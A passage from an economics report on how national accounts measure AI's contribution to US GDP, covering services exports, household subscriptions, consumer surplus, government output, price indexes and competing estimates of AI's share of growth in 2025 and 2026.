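|---|---|---|
| Wider category, third quarter of 2025 | 25.5 | 102 |
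| Computer services, third quarter of 2025 (Carpinelli and colleagues) | 20.5 | 82 |
| Wider category, second quarter of 2026 | 26.1 | 105 |
| Computer services, second quarter of 2026 (Knightley, as published) | 5.5 | 22 |
| Computer services, second quarter of 2026 (Knightley, if $22 billion is one quarter) | 22 | 88 |

Knightley's $22 billion figure for exports of computer services is almost certainly a quarterly amount given as an annual one, so these exports were running at about $88 billion a year in mid-2026. That would make them 84% of the wider category, close to the 80% from Carpinelli and colleagues' figure, whereas $22 billion a year would make them only 21%. His $19 billion figure for imports probably has the same problem, which would make imports about $76 billion a year.

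These exports were worth $88 billion, about 0.3% of GDP and 7% of all American services exports, which ran at $1,257 billion a year according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current receipts from the rest of the world*. Knightley reports that the volume of these exports grew by 15% over the year to the second quarter of 2026 and that imports grew by 7.5%. Even if AI was responsible for all the growth, it added about 0.04 percentage points to GDP growth through exports, or about 0.02 after subtracting imports. So the mistake hardly affects his conclusion that these exports are a small part of the economy.

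The category includes more than AI. Knightley lists foreign subscriptions and payments for use of AI models, but also computer systems design and other digital data services. The category also includes conventional cloud services such as web hosting and database management, which Carpinelli and colleagues think still bring in most of the large cloud companies' revenue.

It also misses some foreign sales. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) says the value of computer-related services can be spread across several categories. For example, it has recorded some software licences with royalties. USITC's *Section I*, a guide to American services trade, combines two BEA lines to get its total for computer services.

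Sales through foreign subsidiaries create a larger gap. BEA notes that these sales usually exceed exports, because companies benefit from having a local office. If a French firm buys computing from an American company's subsidiary in Ireland, and the servers are also in Ireland, the sale counts towards Irish GDP.

The export data still suggest that most of the growth in AI services went to customers in the United States. Exports in the wider category rose by $11.9 billion between 2024 and 2025, about an eighth of the $96.5 billion rise in Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI services. The comparison is rough because part of the estimated rise was free use, some foreign sales may go through subsidiaries, and BEA may be slow to pick up new exporters. Since households spend so little on AI, the U.S. customers were probably mainly businesses.

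## Spending on AI by households and governments

Unlike most firms, households and governments are final buyers of the AI services they pay for. Households still pay very little for AI, and most chatbot users use free versions, which add nothing to measured consumption however useful they are. Statisticians usually value a government agency's output at what it costs to produce, so if AI lowers that cost, the agency's measured output may fall too.

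### Household subscriptions

A household that pays $20 for a month of ChatGPT adds $20 to consumption of services, which has no separate category for AI. Private data often don't separate AI spending either. Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026), which uses the bank's payment records, groups AI with newspapers, magazines and audiobooks. That group made up only 7% of subscription spending in the year to July 2026 but was growing faster than any other.

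Banks isolate AI spending by searching their customers' payments for the names of AI companies. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3% of the bank's customer households paid for AI in early 2026, and the median payment was $20 a month. PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) found a share of 2.0% in March 2026, up from 0.1% in early 2023. Knightley's figures come from these two banks and imply household spending of $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion a year, or 0.002% to 0.004% of GDP.

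An estimate of household AI spending based on the median bill is probably too low, because the median doesn't reflect the size of the largest bills. Among Bank of America households that pay for AI, 7% spent more than $100 a month, while about 60% spent $20 or less. If these groups paid, say, $200 and $20, and the households in between paid $40, the average would be about $39, nearly twice the median. The search for company names probably also misses subscriptions that people buy through a phone's app store or as part of a larger software package.

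Surveys give a much higher number of subscribers. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25.5% of American users said they had access to a paid subscription. The study estimates that there are 115 million adult users, so about 29 million people would have access, compared with about 4 million households in the Bank of America data. Some of the 29 million use a subscription that an employer or relative pays for, and people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than most.

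| Method | Spending per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of households, $20 a month | $0.6 billion | 0.002% |
| 3% of households, $30 a month | $1.4 billion | 0.004% |
| 3% of households, $39 a month | $1.8 billion | 0.006% |
| 29 million people, $20 a month | $7.1 billion | 0.022% |

The bank figures date from early 2026, and the number of subscribers has grown since. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that the share of PNC households paying for AI rose by about 155% in a year. At that pace it would have doubled again by December, raising the third row of the table to about $3.7 billion, or just over 0.01% of GDP. Bank of America's data show slower growth, with 38% more paying households in February 2026 than the 2024 average.

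OpenAI's subscriber numbers are harder to convert into American spending. The total reported in Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) covers the whole world and combines consumers with businesses. More subscribers also don't necessarily mean much more revenue, because many are on a cheaper plan. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reports that the company expected an $8 plan with advertising to bring in most of its new customers. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* (2026), OpenAI expected that plan to grow 36-fold to 112 million users while the $20 plan shrank by 80% to 9 million.

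These forecasts imply about 3 million users on the $8 plan and 45 million on the $20 plan at the start. At American prices, subscribers would rise 2.5-fold, from 48 million to 121 million, but their total monthly payments would rise only 16%, from about $925 million to $1,076 million. Every 10 million American subscribers add about $1 billion a year to consumption on the $8 plan and $2.4 billion on the $20 plan.

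Company revenue gives a rough ceiling on household spending. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI at $14.2 billion in 2025, which is less than 0.05% of American GDP. The figure comes from the research firm Gartner's forecast of end-user spending, which may include some spending by businesses.

Household subscriptions are therefore too small to affect GDP growth noticeably. Even if the $7.1 billion in the table had all been new spending in a single year, it would have added about 0.02 percentage points to growth. Bank of America's analysts think the American consumer market could reach $75 billion a year, or about 0.2% of GDP.

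### Free use

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, and roughly one in twelve paid (Faisal). National accounts treat free chatbot use differently depending on who covers the cost.

If subscribers cover the cost, consumption already includes it as part of what they pay. If investors cover it, GDP does not change, as in the earlier example of a service that an AI company gives away.

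Advertisers are starting to cover some of the cost. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put revenue from advertising in ChatGPT at an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after the advertising launched. If a shoe company pays $100 for such advertisements and sells no more shoes than before, the value added of the AI company and its suppliers rises by $100, the shoe company's falls by $100, and GDP does not change. If the shoe company raises its prices to recover the money, spending on shoes rises by $100, but only because prices are higher, so real GDP still does not change.

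Free AI can also reduce GDP. If a household uses a free chatbot instead of paying a translator $100, it still gets its translation, but consumption falls by $100 unless the household spends the money on something else. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) gives medical triage and legal services as examples of work where recorded output may fall while people are served just as well or better.

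Coyle and Poquiz list three proposed ways to value free digital services: counting the cost of providing them as household consumption, using the price of the paid version, and asking people in surveys how much money they would accept to give up the service. The table applies all three to the 86 million American adults who, based on the survey, use generative AI without a paid subscription. The $2 cost is an assumption because AI companies don't publish what a free user costs them.

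| Method | Value per user per month | Total per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of provision | $2 | $2 billion | 0.006% |
| Price of the $8 plan | $8 | $8 billion | 0.03% |
| Price of the $20 plan | $20 | $21 billion | 0.06% |
| Average compensation in the survey | $124.50 | $128 billion | 0.4% |

Valuing free services at cost fits the accounts best, since BEA already values in-house software and research that way. But if a more efficient model halved the cost of answering a question, the recorded value of the same answers would halve too, unless statisticians adjusted for the change in price.

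The price of the paid version is easy to observe, but it can overstate the value of the free version because the paid version is a better product. The price can also be too low, since someone who declines to pay $8 for extra features might still pay $15 to keep the free version if the company threatened to withdraw it.

### Consumer surplus and GDP-B

Economists use surveys to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a $20 subscription has a monthly surplus of $30. GDP includes the $20 price but not the $30 surplus.

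GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, is a measure that adds the gains from new and free goods to GDP growth. Brynjolfsson, Collis, Diewert, Eggers and Fox set it out in an article in 2025. Brynjolfsson (2025) defines the value of a free good as the compensation a person would need in order to be as well off without it:

value = c(u, p, 0) − c(u, p, z)

Here c is the least a person must spend to reach a level of well-being u at prices p, and z is the amount of the free good. If someone needs $3,000 a month to live at a given standard with a free chatbot and $3,100 without it, the chatbot is worth $100 a month to them. Collis reported in a presentation that, by this method, Facebook alone added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American GDP-B growth from 2004 to 2017.

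Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 1,491 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked whether each user would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen payment of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The researchers fitted a demand curve to the share who refused at each price and took the area under it, up to $500, as the average monthly value per user. They multiplied this by the number of users and by twelve to estimate the total annual value.

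| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the total to $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. Including the $67 billion increase, which equals about 0.2% of GDP, would raise that year's growth by roughly 0.2 percentage points, far more than household subscriptions do.

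The total depends heavily on a small group of users. In March 2026, 12% of users refused $500 to give up AI. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

The $500 limit matters too. In the fitted curve, the share of users who refuse an offer of p dollars is

1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)^β)

where m is the median value and β sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. A median of $11.48 and a refusal rate of 12% at $500 imply that β is about 0.5. When β is below 1, the area under the curve has no upper limit, so the average is whatever the researchers' cap allows. Raising the cap to $1,000 would add about $50 to the average and about $70 billion to the annual total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative, which is true of this curve, but the survey cannot show what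 people would do above $500.

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such bias would probably affect every wave, so the change over time is more reliable than the level. Some of the value may also be counted twice, because almost half of the users surveyed in 2026 used AI for work. For example, if a freelance consultant values a chatbot because it brings in $100 more business a month, that $100 is already in GDP.

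Between March and July 2026, the average value per user fell slightly, and the total rose only because more people were using AI. This is consistent with a point made on the economics blog Conversable Economist that, beyond some level, extra speed and power may be worth little to users.

A more basic objection to comparing AI's consumer surplus with GDP is that GDP was never meant to measure welfare. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the surplus at $97 billion for 2024, against about $7 billion of American revenue for the main providers. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) compared that $97 billion with the $119 billion of value added in the film and sound recording industry, but warned that the comparison may not be sensible, because GDP measures production. A fair comparison would add what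 audiences would have paid for films and music beyond the price they were charged. The same adjustment would apply to tap water, which is cheap but which hardly anyone would give up for a month.

Coyle and Poquiz say that the national accounts measure production rather than welfare, but they want statisticians to develop new measures to accompany them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present consumer surplus as a more direct measure of well-being than GDP, and using it doesn't require changing GDP. The surplus from AI is best left out of estimates of AI's share of GDP growth, because GDP growth does not include the surplus from anything else.

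### Government purchases and output at cost

Government spending on AI counts as final spending. If an agency pays $100 for access to a model, government consumption rises by $100. If it buys servers, government investment rises. If a government laboratory trains a model for its own use, public investment in research rises.

A server that a government agency buys adds to GDP twice, first as investment and then as depreciation. If an agency buys a server for $80 that lasts four years, BEA adds $80 to government investment in the first year and $20 of depreciation to government consumption in each of the four years, because depreciation is part of the cost of the agency's services. If the agency had rented the server from a cloud company instead, the $80 would be private investment and the rent would be government consumption, so total GDP would be about the same.

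BEA's tables show government spending on equipment, software and research, but not how much of it is for AI, so the accounts have no figure for government AI spending in 2025 or 2026. Contract announcements are a poor substitute because they often give the maximum an agency may spend over the life of a contract. In June 2025, for example, the US Department of Defense announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million but committed only about $2 million at the start.

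The output of government agencies is harder to measure. Most public services have no market price, so statisticians value them by adding up the agency's costs, which are pay, purchases and depreciation. An agency's measured output therefore rises and falls with its spending.

Suppose an agency decides 1,000 benefit claims a year with staff who cost $100. It then buys an AI service for $10 and either cuts its staff or keeps them and decides more claims.

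| | Before AI | AI with fewer staff | AI with the same staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $100 | $60 | $100 |
| AI service | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Measured output | $100 | $70 | $110 |
| Claims decided | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

If the agency cuts staff and does the same work for $30 less, its measured output falls by 30%. GDP also falls by $30, unless the government spends the savings on something else or the former staff find other work. If the agency keeps its staff and decides 50% more claims, its measured output rises by only 10%. Adjusting for prices doesn't correct these figures, because pay rates have not changed and statisticians see only that the agency is using less labour.

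A private insurer that made the same staff cuts and kept its prices would still have $100 of sales. Its costs would fall to $70 and its surplus would rise by $30, so its output would not change. The same use of AI can therefore lower measured output in a public agency and leave it unchanged in a company.

Statisticians could instead count the claims decided. The count would be the same in the second column and 50% higher in the third, but it would miss any improvement in the decisions. Coyle and Poquiz expect much of the benefit of AI in public services to come from better results rather than a larger volume of work, and note that existing attempts to measure quality in health and education have often concentrated on volume. If the AI service helped staff reject fewer valid claims, for example, neither the agency's costs nor the number of claims decided would reflect it.

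## Price indexes and real AI output

Real GDP growth, the figure in the headlines, excludes price changes. To calculate it, BEA divides spending on each product by a price index, which economists call a deflator. If spending on servers rises from $100 to $120 while the index rises by 10%, real investment rises by 9%. If the index instead falls by 10%, real investment rises by 33%.

Revised price data accounted for about a third of the increase in BEA's estimate of real growth for the third quarter of 2026. BEA raised that estimate by 0.9 percentage points, but it raised its estimate of current-dollar growth by only 0.6.

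### Adjusting prices for quality

Suppose a cloud company buys ten chips for $100 each, and the next year buys ten new chips that each do twice the work, at the same price. It spends $1,000 in both years, but real investment in the second year depends on whether the price index compares prices per chip or per unit of work.

| What the index compares | Index in year 2 (year 1 = 100) | Real investment in year 2 | Growth |
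|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip | 100 | $1,000 | 0% |
| Price of a fixed amount of computing | 50 | $2,000 | 100% |

Statisticians aim for the second row. BEA takes most of its price data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which usually tracks the prices of identical items from month to month. This is called the matched-model method. Federal Reserve economists Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* how the method can capture quality without measuring it. Once the new chip is on sale, buyers won't pay $100 for an old one that does half the work. The old chip's price drops to $50, and the index falls by half.

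The method depends on competition between old and new products. If the maker stops selling the old chip on the day the new one appears, BLS has no discount to record. If chips are so scarce that the old one still sells for $100, the index doesn't change either.

The alternative is hedonic adjustment, in which statisticians estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product, such as speed or memory, and then track the price of a fixed set of characteristics. As Conversable Economist points out, the consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, although few households paid three-quarters less for a computer, because they bought better ones. Hedonic adjustment works even when old models disappear, but statisticians have to know which characteristics matter. For AI chips, they need to count more than calculations per second, because newer chips also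 have more memory and faster connections to it.

### The price index for computers

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) price index for business investment in computers and peripheral equipment fell steeply for decades and then stopped falling. The table shows average annual changes, calculated from BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*.

| Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|
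| 1995–2000 | −21.5% |
| 2000–2005 | −12.1% |
| 2005–2010 | −8.2% |
| 2010–2015 | −1.4% |
| 2015–2020 | −0.9% |
| 2020–2025 | +1.5% |

The index stood at 101.8 in 2023, 102.1 in 2024 and 103.7 in 2025, so almost all the growth in spending on computers in those years counted as real growth. But quarterly figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis show that the index rose 3.3% in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about 14%. A related index from the bureau, which covers computers sold to households and governments as well as businesses, rose at an annual rate of 13.9%.

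*Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) gives a rate of 13.1% for the third quarter and attributes it to demand for chips. BEA's first-quarter figures make a rate of that size plausible, but Baker took it from the advance estimate. BEA has since lowered its estimate of inflation in all domestic purchases from 3.0% to 2.7% without changing its figure for consumer prices, so it must have cut its estimates for investment or government prices, and most of that change seems to have been in software. Baker also writes that computer prices had been falling for decades until the AI boom, but BEA's index had been roughly flat since about 2013.

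If real investment in computers grew at the 37.4% rate in BEA's advance estimate while prices rose at 13.1%, spending grew at about 55%, and higher prices accounted for roughly a quarter of that growth.

The cost of computing fell before 2026. Soto and colleagues show that the price of leading GPUs has fallen sharply relative to both their speed and their memory bandwidth. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by 142% in 2025 while the amount of computing grew by 214%, so the cost per unit fell by about 23%. It fell by about 21% in 2024. BEA's index rose by 1.6% and 0.3% in those years.

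Part of the gap arises because BEA's index also covers laptops, printers and ordinary servers. If AI servers made up a fifth to a third of purchases and other prices stayed flat, a 22% fall in AI server prices would still have lowered the index by 4% to 7%.

Servers contain memory as well as GPUs, and memory became expensive. Soto and colleagues treat Korean memory prices as a source of cost pressure that could offset cheaper processing. Korinek and McKelvey measure rents rather than purchase prices. They assume that the rent for each type of chip never changes, so the whole fall they measure comes from companies moving to newer chips. That assumption fits 2026 badly, because rents rise when computing is scarce.

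BEA's index may also miss improvements in quality. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, compared the price indexes that BEA uses for consumer goods with those for factory output and imports. Prices of durable goods rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster in the factory and import indexes than in the consumer indexes. The gap was widest for the products whose quality BLS adjusts most. They conclude that the consumer indexes capture more of the improvement in quality, though those indexes also include retailers' margins and cover a different mix of products.

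Even a large error in measured computer prices would have little effect on GDP growth. If computer prices had actually fallen by 5% in 2025, real investment in computers would have grown by about 60% instead of 49%, adding less than 0.1 percentage points to the gross contribution to growth. Most of the computers were imported, so the same correction to import prices would offset nearly all of that. GDP growth is distorted mainly when BEA corrects only one of the two price indexes.

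### One server, two price indexes

Suppose an American company imports a server for $100. BEA's investment price index has not changed since last year, but its import price index has risen by 10%.

| | Spending | Price index (last year = 100) | In last year's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $100 | 100 | $100 |
| Imports | $100 | 110 | $91 |
| Effect on GDP | $0 | | +$9 |

Real GDP rises by $9, although no American produced anything. If the import index had fallen by 10% instead, real imports would be $111 and real GDP would fall by $11.

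The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses different price indexes for imports and investment. In the first quarter of 2026, the index for imported computers, peripherals and parts in BEA's *Imports of goods* rose by 5.2%, while the investment index rose by 3.3%. Domestic prices rose less. In January, the price index for American computer makers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* was 1.0% above its average for the previous quarter. The investment index rose by an amount between the domestic and import figures, as a blend of the two would.

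A blend of import and domestic price indexes gives the right figure for real GDP if BEA knows how much of the equipment is imported. Suppose companies buy $60 of foreign computers, whose prices have risen by 10%, and $40 of American ones, whose prices have not changed. Real investment is about $54.50 plus $40. Subtracting real imports of $54.50 leaves $40, which is what American factories made. If BEA assumed that half the computers were foreign, it would put real investment at about $95.50 and GDP at about $41, or $1 too high.

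The possible error in early 2026 was small. Net imports of computers are around $400 billion a year. If all of them went into investment and their prices rose as fast as the import index, the mismatch between the import and investment price indexes could have added about 0.08 percentage points to annualized growth in the first quarter. Over the year to that quarter, import prices rose by 7.8% and investment prices by 5.0%, which could have added 0.03 points. Both figures are upper limits, because the import index also covers parts and household computers, whose prices may have moved differently.

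For most of the previous decade, the mismatch, if there was one, made growth look lower than it was. Between 2017 and the end of 2025, the investment index rose by 4% and the import index fell by 8%. The import index has risen faster than the investment index only since the middle of 2025, so this error does not explain AI investment's earlier contribution to growth.

Price indexes also miss savings that buyers get by changing suppliers. If a company used to pay $100 for an American server and switches to an identical Mexican one for $80, neither index falls, because each tracks only its own suppliers. BEA then understates real imports and overstates GDP. Atalay and colleagues cite an estimate that this "offshoring bias" overstated productivity growth in American manufacturing by 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in the 1990s and 2000s.

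### Software with AI features

Imports offset most errors in computer prices but not in software prices, because American companies mostly produce software themselves. The price index for household software had fallen by an average of 5.3% a year for 25 years. Between November 2025 and March 2026, it rose at an annual rate of 73%, according to Barbarino and colleagues.

Some of that increase came from products other than software. BEA was using a BLS consumer price index that also covers flash drives and blank discs, which BEA's software category excludes. Flash drive prices rose about 70% over those months, largely because data centres were buying so much memory. Barbarino and colleagues estimate that these items account for 8 to 21 of the 73 points. By raising the index, the construction of AI data centres made American households appear to be buying less software than they were.

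Software companies also raised prices as they added AI features. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to a $10 subscription and raises the price to $13. BLS makes no explicit quality adjustment for software, so it may record a 30% price increase and no change in quantity. If the assistant is worth $3 to the household, the quality-adjusted price has not risen and the household is buying 30% more. The index may also count extra use as inflation when a company raises a flat fee because its customers use the assistant more often.

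To see how much quality might matter, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 117 benchmark results and used the improvement as a proxy for higher quality. In one scenario, this adjustment and the removal of flash drives together offset well over half of the price increase.

The effect on GDP was, at least briefly, larger than anything in the computer indexes. Software prices added two-thirds of a point to annualized core consumer inflation over the four months. Core consumption is about 60% of GDP, so this lowered annualized real GDP growth by roughly 0.4 points. If half the price increase was an error, measured growth was about 0.2 points too low. The effect is smaller over a full year. The Richmond Fed puts the category's twelve-month contribution to headline consumer inflation at just over 0.15 points, a record. If half of that was an error,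 measured GDP growth was about 0.05 points too low.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since changed the index. Its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced a composite that adds producer prices for game software and hosting services. The new index gives flash drives less weight but does not measure the quality of AI features.

### A price index for AI output

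Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure quality directly. They used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, and grouped the models into tiers by benchmark score. Each month, they compared the lowest price in each tier with the previous month's lowest, leaving out tiers that had not existed then, and chained the monthly changes into one index.

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. The index fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. If a million tokens cost $10, the same number from an equally capable model would cost about 29 cents a year later. But response lengths on benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a year, so a job that cost $10 would cost about 63 cents a year later, a fall of 94%.

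Korinek and McKelvey divide spending on inference by this index. In 2025, spending rose 2.4-fold and the price fell 16-fold, so output rose about 39-fold, or by 3,754%. For training and other research, computing power more than tripled and better methods made each unit nearly three times as effective, so output grew 788%. Averaging the two rates with equal weights gives 2,271% for AI production as a whole. BEA's formula for combining quantities gives less weight to products whose prices are falling rapidly, and would give about 1,750% for the same two growth rates.

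These figures are sensitive to the length adjustment, which comes from benchmark questions rather than customers' work. An AI agent that writes and tests a program may use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. The table changes only how fast tokens per task grow.

| Growth in tokens per task | Fall in price per task | Growth of inference, 2025 | Growth of AI production, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
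| None | 97% | 8,400% | 4,600% |
| 2.2-fold (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | 3,750% | 2,270% |
| 5-fold | 86% | 1,600% | 1,200% |
| 10-fold | 71% | 750% | 770% |

Benchmark scores are a weak guide to value. If a customer pays $10 per million tokens for the best model in both years, the index counts this year's purchase as 35 times last year's. But the customer may think this year's model is only somewhat better, or may be using a powerful model for a job a cheaper one could do. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge both problems.

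These are posted prices, and large customers negotiate their own. This is partly why Soto and colleagues decided not to publish a token price series. They also note that a more capable model may cost more per token but use fewer tokens for a task, so comparing prices per token can mislead in either direction.

Korinek and McKelvey measure spending by the cost of computing but prices by what customers pay, so they also assume that AI companies' profit margins did not change. Suppose a company spends $60 on computing and sells the answers for $90. The next year it spends $60 again and sells the same answers for $75. Dividing $60 by a price that has fallen by a sixth gives $72 of output, a 20% increase, even though output did not change. The estimated price fall is so large that margins would have to shrink enormously to explain most of it, but they could explain some.

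The fall in AI prices may have slowed in 2026. Korinek and McKelvey wrote in May that rising computing prices and rapid growth in business use could slow it. Memory and computer prices have risen since then, which also suggests a slower fall, but these prices affect the cost of supplying tokens and do not measure what customers paid.

Growth of 2,000% in AI production does not produce matching growth in GDP, because most AI services are intermediate inputs. Suppose an insurer pays $100 a year for an AI service, and the quality-adjusted price halves. In the first year's prices, the AI company now produces $200 of services and the insurer uses up $200. If the insurer sells the same number of policies, real GDP is unchanged. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed into final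 products, which they call an upper bound. They do not claim that the current error is large enough to matter for the headline figures.

For household purchases, by contrast, even a very small amount of spending can matter to GDP growth. Suppose households spent $7.1 billion on AI subscriptions in each of two years, which is the highest estimate, and BEA applied a 94% fall in price. Real purchases would rise 16-fold, which would add nearly 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth under BEA's contribution formula. With the $1.8 billion estimate based on bank data, the addition would be less than 0.05 points. In practice, BEA records none of this growth, because a $20 subscription that still costs $20 shows no change in price.

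### The debate over semiconductor prices

Economists had a similar argument about computer chips. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued in 2018 that the official producer price index greatly understated how fast chip prices had fallen since 2000, mainly because BLS made no hedonic adjustment. Atalay and colleagues report that BLS adopted one partly in response.

Productivity growth in the United States slowed in the mid-2000s, and some economists suspected that poor price indexes were hiding the gains from digital technology. Such errors can explain a slowdown only if they get worse over time. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf tested this explanation in 2016, and Syverson did so in 2017. Korinek and McKelvey summarise these studies as finding that the errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that they did not match the pattern of slowdowns across countries.

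Atalay and colleagues support that conclusion with newer data. They estimate that poor quality adjustment understated annual productivity growth in durable goods manufacturing by 1.4 percentage points between 1997 and 2023. It overstated growth by about 0.25 points in the much larger non-manufacturing sector, because companies there were using better equipment and materials than the figures showed. The errors were also slightly larger before 2009 than after, so correcting them would not remove the productivity slowdown.

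Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually affect GDP differently from better chips. Better chips made workers more productive, so their effect on GDP was limited by what people could do with them. If AI does the work itself, the relevant comparison may shift from last year's AI to the wages of the people who did the job before.

Price indexes are poorly suited to comparing a new AI service with the service it replaces. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study in which Hausman found that the consumer price index for telecommunications was rising about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because BLS had been slow to include mobile phones. AI services could cause the same error. If a household replaces a $100 translator with a $20 subscription that does the job equally well, its real consumption of translation has not changed and the price has fallen by 80%. But BLS tracks the prices of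 translators and subscriptions separately, and neither has changed, so BEA records an $80 fall in real consumption.

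## Estimates of AI's share of US growth

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment added "basically zero" to growth in all of 2025. Both started from BEA data, but their estimates differ, mainly because they counted different things as AI and treated imports differently. Furman's figure also looks larger because it is a share of very slow growth.

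### Estimates for 2025

Furman's 92% appears to be a share of GDP growth, though accounts differ. His original post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*, refers to GDP growth and adds that GDP without these categories grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. This matches BEA's figures at the time, which showed growth of −0.6% in the first quarter and 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. Taking away 92% of that, or about 1.5 percentage points, leaves 0.1%. Carpinelli and colleagues instead describe the 92% as a share of the increase in demand, and Furman himself spoke of what went into "GDP or into demand" in an interview transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*.

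Other gross estimates for the same six months are lower. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates of 1.1 points from J.P. Morgan and 70% of growth from Evercore ISI, an investment research firm. The two agree, since 70% of 1.6 is about 1.1. The growth rates Carpinelli and colleagues give for Furman's own categories also imply an average of 1.1 points, so his figure looks high even before subtracting imports. He may have used an earlier version of the data.

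J.P. Morgan also said that AI spending was adding more to US growth than consumer spending, and Fortune (2025) reported a similar estimate from Renaissance Macro Research. In the data that Carpinelli and colleagues use, consumer spending added 2.1 percentage points over the two quarters combined, while information processing equipment and software added 2.2 before subtracting imports and 0.9 after. In the third quarter, consumer spending added 2.4 points and technology added 0.2.

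*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, estimates AI's contribution over the first nine months of 2025. It counts four categories, which *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) lists as information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. Peerlabs (2026), a briefing for technology managers, gives the result as 0.97 percentage points before subtracting imports. Gizmodo reports that AI-related investment made up 39% of growth in the third quarter, but that is almost certainly the share for all nine months. Growth averaged 2.5% over the three quarters, and 0.97 is 39% of that. In the third quarter alone, 39% would have been 1.7 points, far more than the 0.2 that equipment and software added.

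When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, AI's contribution to first-quarter growth fell from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points and 0.2 points in the next two quarters. They put the average at about 20% of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures give about 15%.

For the whole year, Peerlabs collects two more estimates that allow for imports. MRB Partners, a research firm, estimated about 0.9 points gross and 0.4 to 0.5 net. Joseph Politano, who writes the newsletter Apricitas Economics, estimated about 0.2 net. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gives 0.4 points, or 0.6 if BEA were to fully measure investment in computing equipment.

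Gizmodo traces Hatzius's "basically zero" to an interview with the Atlantic Council, a think tank. This was probably the 8 January public conversation recorded in the Atlantic Council's *AI, supply chains, and trade resets* (2026). If so, he spoke before BEA had published any estimate for the last quarter of 2025. His reason, quoted in Futurism, was that "most AI equipment is imported". His view matches earlier work at Goldman, whose economists estimated that AI had added about 0.1 points a year to official growth since 2022, and about 0.3 points a year to what they called true GDP (Lichtenberg, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*, 2025).

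### Estimates for 2026

In their July 2026 note, Soto and colleagues estimated that AI-related investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter, after subtracting part of net computer imports. Without that subtraction, the contribution was 1.18 points.

Knightley calculated AI's share of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 under three definitions. All information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction made up 50.2% of growth. Computers and software alone made up 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors reduced this to 36%. He rounded the last figure down to a third because some of the spending had nothing to do with AI.

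Knightley's deduction for imports looks small. It lowers AI's share of growth by 8 percentage points, which is less than 0.2 points of GDP growth if GDP grew by a little over 2% that year. Soto and colleagues subtract only part of the imports, yet their deduction averaged 0.36 points in the three quarters to early 2026. One possible reason is that Knightley adjusts trade for inflation with an American producer price index for electronic components, not with import prices. Chip prices had surged, and if that index rose faster than the prices of imported computers, his method understates the growth in real imports.

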